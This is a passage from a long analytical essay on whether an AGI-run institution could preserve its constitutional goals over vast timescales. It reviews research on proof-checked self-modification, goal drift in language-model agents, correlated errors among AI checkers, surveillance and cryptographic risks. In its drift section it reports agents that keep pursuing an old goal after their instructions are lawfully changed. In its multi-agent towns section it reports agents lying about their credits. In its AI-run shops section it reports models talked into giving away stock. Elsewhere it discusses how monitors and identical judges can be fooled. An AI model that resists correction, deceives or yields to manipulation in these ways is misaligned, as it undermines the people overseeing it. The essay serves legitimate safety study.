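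*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of that kind for agents that follow "updateless decision theory". Such an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it knew which situation it would face. This removes one common reason for self-modification. An ordinary agent may want to modify itself so that it will resist blackmail, for example, but an updateless agent already resists if that is the policy it would have chosen in advance.

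Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation at once. If its reward depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it can never gain by modifying itself. But this agent leaves no decisions to its later self, so it never has to trust that later self. A more realistic theorem covers an agent that makes each decision when the time comes, but the theorem needs much stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation and may not cause further modifications. The agent must also know how valuable its future choices will be without knowing what they are, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

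They expect researchers can relax the limit on self-modification, though not completely. An agent can never observe all the consequences of a change that affects it forever, so it cannot fully learn from experience whether such changes are good. These changes matter most for an institution meant to last a million years.

Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle to one strict way of trusting a successor. Researchers have found several partial ways around it, but none yet applies to anything like a real AGI. When he announced the tiling paper, Yudkowsky argued that someone who couldn't say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building Deep Blue. A critic replied that AI could take so many forms that research on a single formal model would probably be irrelevant. The chess comparison is a good reason to study simple models, but it doesn't show that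 this model resembles the AGI that founders will have.

### What would the proof have to prove?

AI now writes computer-checked proofs of major theorems, so finding a proof is much less of an obstacle than it was when MIRI began this work. Checking a proof was always easier than finding one. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the physicist Max Tegmark says a checker can take as little as 300 lines of code. An institution could therefore let a very capable AGI write a proof too long for anyone to read, while trusting only the small program that checks it.

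*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) shows how this could work for software that modifies itself. Anyone, including a language model, may propose changes, but each change must come with evidence that a small trusted "gate" can check. In one demonstration, the software is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Someone proposes that a number written in front of other numbers should multiply them, so that "2 3 4" gives 24. The gate accepts the change because a checked proof shows that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a different change that would double every numerical answer. The gate's own rules can change too, but only if another gate one level up approves.

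The interpreter has an exact definition of what must stay the same, but nobody has one for a goal such as protecting free elections. The institution could try several substitutes for an exact definition.

- It could require the new AGI to behave exactly like the old one. This would allow a faster program or a move to new chips, but not an AGI with better judgement.
- It could copy Amin's rule and require the new AGI to agree with the old one wherever the old one had an answer. This would allow new abilities but forbid the correction of old mistakes.
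- It could require the new AGI to pass a long list of tests. A proof could establish that it passes them all, but not that it would behave well in other situations.

A more ambitious definition would have to describe free elections in terms that apply to every future society, which brings back the problem of changing concepts. Better theorem provers won't solve this, because they can only prove the statement somebody gives them.

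Founders could settle for proving narrower claims. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* that chips, laboratories and drones should be unable to operate without a proof of safety. If a terrorist used AGI to design a virus, for example, the chips running the AGI, the machine making the DNA and the drones spreading the virus would each need a proof that the terrorist could not supply. The institution could similarly require its weapons to check for a valid court order. It might then survive some drift in its AGIs' goals, but the judges who issue the orders would still need the right goal.

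Tomasik reports a more basic doubt from Waser, who suspected that a system may have to give up some of its capacity for "unbounded learning" to make proofs about itself possible. Tomasik agrees, and adds that AGI seems most likely to come from learned systems that nobody can easily interpret. Amin's history of self-modifying software partly supports them. Early systems, including a 1980s program called Eurisko that invented new rules of thumb for itself, were flexible but very hard to reason about, and researchers turned to more restricted tools. But Amin blames the lack of practical ways to check changes and thinks researchers can now have both flexibility and proof. This seems plausible for ordinary software, but Waser's doubt still applies to an AGI whose values are spread across a trillion learned parameters.

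### A goal kept in a separate module

The institution could do without some of these proofs if it never let the AGI edit its goal. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested an AI that can change its beliefs but not how it thinks or how it makes decisions, with its goal being part of how it makes decisions. This AI could not overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, even if it decided to.

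The commenter also identified the main weakness, which is that the goal makes sense only in terms of the beliefs. Suppose the protected module contains the instruction "enforce the result of every free election", and the learning part of the AGI decides which elections were free. A change in that part could reverse what the AGI does without changing the module. Founders could protect the concept of a free election too, but it depends on other concepts, such as coercion, citizenship and consent, and fixing more of these would leave the AGI able to learn less.

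A module would still protect against direct edits, and it would work fairly well for a goal that is simple to test, such as keeping a particular monument standing. It would protect a constitution's wording much better than its meaning.

### An AGI that never upgrades

Founders could also decide never to upgrade. Human-level AGI may be enough to run the institution, so a dominant institution could keep using its first approved model indefinitely. Many current models already stay fixed between releases. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers have usually kept training separate from use, so that evaluators can test a fixed model and rely on the result until the next update.

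But an AGI can change its behaviour even if its weights stay fixed. Another commenter on the tiling paper remarked that any agent that takes in information is, in a sense, constantly modifying itself. If the AGI keeps notes for its later copies, those notes can affect the copies' decisions as much as an upgrade would. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that values could spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. Resetting the copies would not remove a harmful idea if they then read it again in the shared notes.

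An institution that never upgrades its model has to control its records as carefully as its software. It also keeps every flaw in the first model and could fall behind any rival that keeps improving. If it has no rivals and its AIs can work with little lasting memory, freezing the model is probably the safest choice. It will still have to move the model to new hardware as old chips wear out, but it can easily test whether the goal has stayed the same, because the new machine only has to give exactly the same outputs as the old one. Engineers can prove this for the software and check it repeatedly on the chips.

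### Small upgrades and many checkers

If the institution does need better AGI, it can upgrade in small steps and have many older models check each new one. Suppose one proposed upgrade in a thousand would corrupt the goal, and each checker misses a tenth of the bad ones. With eight checkers, if their errors are independent, the chance that an upgrade is bad and gets through is one in a hundred billion, which is the rate Yudkowsky's billion changes require.

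Like the institution's judges and storage sites, however, the checkers are unlikely to be independent. *What are the odds?* (2025) discusses this problem using the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when something passes through a hole in every layer of protection. Suppose one bad upgrade in a million exploits a flaw that all the checkers share. The risk per upgrade is then about one in a billion, however many checkers there are, and the AGI has only a 37% chance of getting through a billion upgrades without such a failure. Over 10,000 upgrades, the shared flaw adds a total risk of one in 100,000. Reducing the number of upgrades can therefore help more than adding checkers.

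Splitting one upgrade into ten smaller steps makes the whole change safer only if each step has less than a tenth of the original risk. Each step may well be that safe, since a checker can understand a slightly better model more easily than a much better one. But ten small changes can each look harmless and still add up to a large one. The institution should therefore compare every new model with the stored original as well as with the one before it, though this becomes harder as the models grow more capable.

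The institution also does not need to keep improving its AGI for a million years. Suppose it could reach the best design it will ever need in 1,000 upgrades. If each upgrade had a one in 100,000 chance of permanently corrupting the goal, the goal would have about a 99% chance of surviving all of them. The institution could spend a century on each upgrade, finish in 100,000 years and then freeze the design.

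## What today's AI agents show about drift and shared mistakes

Researchers can't test a design for 100,000 years, but they can study today's AI agents, which are language models that can act, for example by trading shares or hiring staff. No company built these agents to last, so their failures reveal mechanisms that founders would have to plan for, not limits on what a dominant institution could achieve after centuries of work. Their successes also prove little, because the experiments last months at most.

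### Holding a goal under pressure

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put four language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund. Standing instructions gave each model a goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The model then received news of more profitable rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, though none directly told it to change its goal. The researchers scored drift by what the model bought. A score of 0 means the model followed its goal as faithfully as it did without the pressure, and 1 is the largest possible drift.

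Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure favoured low emissions, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the two were reversed. Telling the models that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

In a harder test, the models were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Three of the four drifted substantially, and longer spells of profit-seeking made the drift worse. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some it already held. In general, the models were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones.

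The constitutional AGI could face the same problem. Suppose it suspends elections during an epidemic and has to restore them afterwards. By then its records would contain years of emergency decisions. It might hold the next election on time but leave some emergency powers in force.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they filled the record with examples of the model giving nonsense replies, drift increased. The researchers call these results only suggestive evidence that the models were copying their own past behaviour.

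### Drift that passes to a successor

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the newer models. They then had each model take over a fund from an older one, GPT-4o mini, which had drifted from its goal over 30 rounds. Several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. When the history was longer and included a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Other models often identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the shares their predecessor should have sold.

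Each result comes from only ten runs, and a similar experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, the results support the worry that a clerk reset every night could pick up its old habits from yesterday's files. The institution could give each clerk a short statement of the facts instead, but whoever writes the statement would have to read the files and could pick up the same habits.

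Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents would accept a new goal. Halfway through a run, they changed the standing instructions from maximising profit to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of the same Claude model that reasons at length before acting usually switched. An AGI that behaved like the first two would appear loyal until citizens passed an amendment, and would then ignore the amendment. Founders therefore need to test separately whether an AGI resists improper changes and whether it accepts proper ones.

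### Character in long conversations

A language model can play many characters, and companies train it to play a helpful assistant by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. The characters differed most along one direction in that activity, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end.

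The researchers then tracked this direction through conversations of up to 15 exchanges. The models stayed close to the assistant while helping with programming or writing, but moved away from it when a user described emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. Models that had moved further away were more likely to give harmful answers.

A model's position depended mainly on the latest message and much less on its earlier positions. This is mildly reassuring, because such drift need not build up like Hanson's random walk, where each step starts from the last. It is more worrying that the institution's judges may have to decide whether emulations and clerks have experiences, a subject similar to those that moved these models furthest. Debate may not make the judges more stable either, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment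 in which instructions to debate made the characters of AI agents less stable.

Lu and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to push a model's activity back up whenever it fell below a normal level along the assistant direction. This cut harmful answers to role-playing tricks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills. An institution could use a similar measurement to spot a judge behaving strangely. But the measurement tracks distance from a familiar character, so it could miss a judge that misread "free election" while remaining a calm and helpful assistant.

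### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Goals could also drift when an institution trains new AGIs on the work of older ones. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. Inspectors could read every line of such training data and find nothing wrong.

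Researchers disagree about how robust this effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights alone and learning a compact set of adjustments to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized set of adjustments and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as during training, but in only 13% when given none. Before training, the figure was 9%.

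Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while training all of a model's weights. They also passed preferences between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually much more weakly. Among students that named the animal more often than any untreated student did, the typical increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but less than one point when the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order.

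Both groups may be right, since Tang and colleagues used much smaller models. Either way, close relatives are the most exposed, and an institution that starts all its AGIs from one stored original would have only close relatives. Founders could use teachers with a different origin or change the training itself. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that substantially reduces the transfer while the student still learns much of what it should. Rewording the teacher's data was less dependable, and the trait often survived. However, a fondness for wolves is much simpler than an interpretation of a constitution, and these experiments do not show that a whole interpretation could pass through lists of numbers.

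### Societies and shops left to run

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten AI agents in each of five copies of a town for 15 days and gave them a constitution. Agents could vote to change the rules, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. The towns differed only in which language models ran the agents.

| Model running the agents | Agents alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | Self-government |
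|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate voting, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all gone within four days | Rose quickly | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | No votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | Most votes, with many against |

The orderly Claude town had a perfect record on crime, but it also had the most proven lies. Eighteen times, an agent said it had no credits left, usually while begging for more, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some.

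The Claude agents also added 32 articles to their constitution. At that pace, they would add about 780 a year. Hanson expects this kind of accumulation to make institutions rigid. The experiment did not test whether the agents obeyed their new articles.

The agents behaved differently depending on which other agents they lived with. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude agents broke no rules in the all-Claude town, but did so in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the society around it. The evidence is thin, because the figures come from one representative run of each town, and the Grok town lasted only four days. Still, it is a good reason not to approve an AGI judge on the basis of tests it took alone if it will work among thousands of other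 AGIs.

AI-run businesses test agents over longer periods. The start-up Andon Labs first put an AI in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's offices. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the AI lost money, let staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters later manipulated an AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock.

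Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. The shop was losing money by September 2026. Another agent, Mona, has managed a café in Stockholm since April. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) describes how Mona set the menu, hired an employee and applied for permits, running about every half hour to deal with whatever had come in. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that seven months after opening, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as customers spent.

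These losses are weak evidence about AGI, which by definition could run a café at least as well as any particular person. The giveaways matter more for an institution, because the reporters got them just by talking to the vending machine, without altering its software or instructions. Any institution that serves citizens has to let them talk to it.

### How failure grows with the length of a task

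Today's agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they fail more often as tasks get longer. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need, and found that this explained the results on a set of research and engineering tasks fairly well. Under this rule, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one day would complete half of one-day tasks, a quarter of two-day tasks and an eighth of three-day tasks.

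Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found a falling failure rate for every model. Hamilton's formula for the chance of success is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. A *k* of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower *k* means that the rate falls as the task goes on. AI agents have a *k* of about 0.6 and humans about 0.37. The table applies the formula to three workers who each complete half of one-day tasks.

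| Length of task | Constant failure rate | Rate falls as it does for AI agents | Rate falls as it does for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working day | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 working days | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 250 working days | Practically zero | About 1 in 200 million | About 1 in 200 |

The last row goes far beyond the data, but it shows how much the shape of the curve matters. The shape also matters for very reliable work. Ord notes that two curves that fit almost equally well differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time. An institution needs far better reliability than 99%, and nobody yet knows which curve is right at that level.

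A falling failure rate also does not prove that agents become steadier as they work. The rate would fall anyway if some tasks suited an agent better than others, just as it would among states that differed in sturdiness.

### A million steps without a mistake

An institution could avoid long tasks by splitting them into short ones. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

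The researchers asked a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which went into the next request. It never saw the rest of the history, so it had no long record of its own behaviour to copy.

For every move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and the wrong answers are all the same. The right answer then wins with probability

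1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

where *k* here is the lead required. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the lead makes an enormous difference.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

At this error rate, each extra vote lets the system take a thousand times as many steps with the same reliability. The redundancy needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, as it does with von Neumann's unreliable machine parts.

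The calculation assumes that one wrong answer doesn't make the next more likely. To make repeated errors less likely, the system discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Once answers passed about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten. Discarding suspect answers mattered most on moves where the model's reasoning tended to go wrong every time. One move still needed 18 rounds before an answer won, but the system solved the puzzle without error.

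This puzzle suits the method very well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so every move had only one right answer. The positions of the disks contained all the information the model needed, and a program could count votes by checking whether answers were identical. Much of an institution's routine work, such as changing a voter's address on the electoral roll, is similar.

Nobody knows how to divide the case of the woman with ten thousand copies of herself into a million small steps with definite answers, and a judge who saw only one step might miss the point of the clause. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct verdict to 23%.

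### Five judges and one shared flaw

If five judges each have an independent 1% chance of reaching the wrong verdict, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose each case also has a 0.1% chance of exploiting a flaw all the judges share.

| Number of judges | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
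| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared flaw, a fifth judge helps very little and a ninth hardly at all. Halving the chance of the flaw would help far more than adding a thousand judges.

Engineers were studying shared mistakes long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program was reliable on its own, but across a million tests, two or more failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

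Language models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

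Suppose three models vote on a question with four options, and only one model is right. If the other two choose different wrong answers, the three-way split reveals a problem. If they choose the same wrong answer, they outvote the model that is right. With a 60% chance that they agree, this happens nearly twice as often as it would if they chose wrong answers at random.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their makers and designs differed. Part of the reason may be that accurate models miss only the hardest questions, where wrong answers tend to be the same. Mistakes in the answer key could also make several correct models look wrong together. Neither explanation would help the institution much, because it most needs its judges to get the hard cases right. Founders who train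 five judges from five different originals should still expect some benefit, but less than the amount calculated for independent judges.

### AI that vouches for other AI

The design for a durable institution relies on AIs to check other AIs, but the checkers share some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They gave too little credit to stronger models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. An institution that asked its old AGI to approve a more capable successor could therefore reject real improvements and miss the faults that both AGIs share.

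Checks work better when inspectors have records to compare claims against. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, an AI searched the agents' words and actions for lies. It raised 28 alarms about the mixed town. The ledger and other records confirmed only 12, seven were false alarms, and nobody could settle the other nine. The AI sometimes accused agents of inventing thefts and fires that had really happened. An institution should therefore give its inspectors as many records as it can, such as a record of how each clerk expected the judges to rule. But there is no such record for checking whether the judges themselves have understood the constitution.

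The same gap appears in safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure was measurable, so the agents could test a method, see whether the score improved and try again.

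AI does much worse when it has to judge an idea without such a score. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. That is about 55 matches, nine more than guessing would give on average. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had become much more capable in other ways over those months, so founders cannot assume that good judgement about safety will develop along with other abilities.

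If checkers cannot rely on an AGI's behaviour or arguments, they can try to examine its internal workings, where recent findings are more encouraging. Many researchers have thought that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, mixes several unrelated concepts, which would make networks very hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In November 2026, researchers at Anthropic also found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

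This strengthens the hope in *AGI and Lock-in* that a rich institution could have a million AGIs analyse a network piece by piece. But a list of what every neuron does still falls short of explaining the whole system's goals. If an AGI has come to misunderstand free elections, each neuron involved might have a clear job, such as recognising ballots or crowds, and the mistake might lie in how the neurons work together.

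AIs would also have to do most of the reading, and a checker that shared the AGI's misunderstanding could see the mistake and judge it normal. The institution could measure this danger by planting known faults in copies of the AGI and counting how many the checkers miss. It could plant only faults that someone had thought of, so human critics and AIs with a different origin would be valuable for suggesting more.

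## Whether a dominant institution could withstand rivals, disasters and distance

Even with loyal staff and good checkers, the institution could fall to an outside threat. The argument that it would survive assumes that it is already dominant, can make as many loyal AGIs as it likes, and wants to stay in control.

Finnveden and colleagues begin by noting that past rulers needed miners, clerks and soldiers, who could bring down a regime by refusing to work. If loyal AGIs ran the mines and power stations, a general strike would not harm the institution. Opponents could harm it only through active resistance, and a loyal AGI could be watching everything they did.

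Serious plots also tend to need many steps. If a plot takes ten steps and the watchers have an independent 90% chance of noticing each step, only one attempt in ten billion goes unseen. But plotters who discover a blind spot that all the watchers share could take all ten steps unnoticed.

An AI is harder to monitor than a person, because a loyal AGI may not understand what a more capable system is doing. The institution would therefore have to keep the most capable AI for itself, perhaps by banning any that are more capable.

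### Weapons, rivals and departures

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests, more tentatively, that the institution might not need to watch everybody if it could stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for space.

Only a weapon with worldwide effects could destroy every copy of the institution. Preventing such weapons might take extensive surveillance, but any civilisation that wanted to survive would face the same problem. A rival power should be easier to spot, since an army able to challenge the institution would need factories, energy and many machines.

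Departures threaten the institution because people who left could spend centuries building a civilisation beyond its reach. They might need few resources to start. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If an hour of the Sun's output were divided among craft bound for 100 billion stars, each would get about 2% of the energy that humanity now uses in a year. In a much larger economy, a rich faction could supply that much energy for a craft. The institution would have to guard against departures until it controlled the accessible resources in space.

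### What it would cost to watch everyone

Finnveden and his co-authors also consider assigning one AGI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world now produces annually.

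Computing has become cheaper since then. By the mid-2020s, a single H100, a newer chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour. That speed is at the bottom of the range the paper gives for the eight older chips, so the second row of the table is optimistic.

| Price of one watcher per hour | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Compared with world output of about $120 trillion |
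|---|---|---|
| $10 | $700 trillion | 6 times |
| $2.50 | $175 trillion | 1.5 times |
| 17 cents | $12 trillion | 10% |
| 1.7 cents | $1.2 trillion | 1% |

To cut the cost to 1% of today's output, the price would have to fall about 600-fold from its 2022 level, or 150-fold from $2.50 an hour. According to figures in *AGI and Lock-in*, the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a 150-fold fall would take 9 to 28 years. Current chips are approaching physical limits, which could slow the decline, but AGI could speed up research and make the world richer. If the economy grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, 17 cents an hour would be cheap enough.

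Rental prices also don't show how much hardware the institution would need. Eight billion H100s, at 700 watts each, would use more than 1.5 times the electricity the world now generates. Universal human-level surveillance is therefore impossible today, but it seems achievable for a civilisation with AGI and a few decades of fast growth.

The institution could monitor everyone more cheaply by having simple programs screen all the footage and pass 1% of it to a human-level AGI. At $2.50 per hour of footage, the AGI's share of the cost would be about $1.75 trillion a year. But plotters might learn what the simple programs miss.

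Digital minds could increase the computing power needed for surveillance. If a woman made ten thousand copies of herself, the institution would need ten thousand more watchers. If each watcher used as much computing power as the mind it watched, surveillance would take half of all computing power. An institution that wanted to watch everyone this closely would have to limit how many minds its citizens could run.

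### Central control as a weakness

Cybersecurity is the main uncertainty that Finnveden and colleagues raise about keeping control. They suggest that centralising power could allow some hacks to cause worldwide trouble when they would otherwise do limited damage. A hacker who took over one country's army today would still face all the others, but the dominant institution would have the only army, so no other could oppose a hacker who took it over.

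Hacking is already getting easier. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A dominant institution would have far more computing power than any attacker and could search its own software for flaws first. It could also use mathematical proof to rule out whole classes of programming mistakes, but an attacker would need only one flaw that the institution had missed.

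Identical staff make this worse, because an attacker can look for a message that misleads every copy of a judge, whereas random faults rarely affect all the copies in the same way. If one message in a billion would mislead them all, someone who tested three billion messages on a stolen copy would have a 95% chance of finding one. Even without a copy to practise on, reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its stock.

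Storing the AGI in many places protects it from disasters but gives thieves more targets. If there are 1,000 sites, each with a one in a million chance of a leak every year, a copy will leak about once every thousand years. Over a million years, the institution should expect opponents to obtain copies of the AGIs that serve as its judges and have plenty of time to study them.

The institution could limit the damage from hackers by using judges with different origins, keeping messages from the public away from the machines that command the army, and delaying irreversible orders. An order to abolish the courts, for example, might take effect only after a year, once several differently built systems had confirmed it. These delays would slow the institution's response to a real emergency. Giving regional commanders more independence would also help against hackers, but it would bring back the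 risk that the regions come to disagree.

### How the army knows who gave an order

When the president ordered the army to keep her in office, the robots refused because the court had ruled against her. She might instead forge a ruling in her favour. Today, a court could prevent this by digitally signing its rulings. It would use a secret number, its private key, to compute a signature for each ruling, and anyone could check the signature with a matching public key. To forge a signature, the president would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe, but have not proved, is too hard.

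In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company, independently, to discover flaws in some of the codes that keep internet traffic secure. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

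A durable institution's cryptography can fail even when its hardware is sound, every copy of its software is intact and all its staff are loyal. A single discovery can weaken every device that relies on the same mathematics. Error correction cannot prevent this, because the stored program contains no error.

Expert review gives only limited protection. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, an AI model found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halves the strength of its keys. For a small version of the scheme, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The review is meant to find such flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, and no working system used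 HAWK. Its larger keys are still impractical to attack.

The new standards have not been proven secure either. In late November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics they use, which involves many-dimensional grids called lattices. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The attack is no danger to a bank, but it matters more over a million years. The usual response to stronger attackers is to make keys longer. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that scaling up the standards in a certain way would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed.

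Cryptographers who reviewed the attack recommend combining schemes based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. Suppose discoveries break each scheme once a century on average and replacing it takes a year. If the discoveries were independent, two schemes would be broken at the same time about once in 5,000 years, and four about once in 25 million years. But one discovery could break several schemes together. The risk should shrink as mathematicians run out of major discoveries, so most of it may come early in the institution's life.

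Replacing a scheme can also be difficult. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the US National Security Agency's advice to government departments, including a warning that the parts of a device that check whether its most basic software is genuine may be hard or impossible to update after purchase. Founders might want those parts to be unchangeable so that nobody could reprogram the army, but then they could not replace the scheme if it were broken. If they made the parts replaceable, a forger might replace them too.

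### Authentication that no discovery can break

One method avoids unproven mathematics altogether. Battarbee, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Authentication in Quantum Networks*, describe "universal hashing", in which the sender and receiver share a secret key and use it only once. A simplified version computes a tag *t* for a message *m* as

*t* = (*am* + *b*) mod *p*

where *a* and *b* are the secret key, *p* is a prime number that everyone knows, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*.

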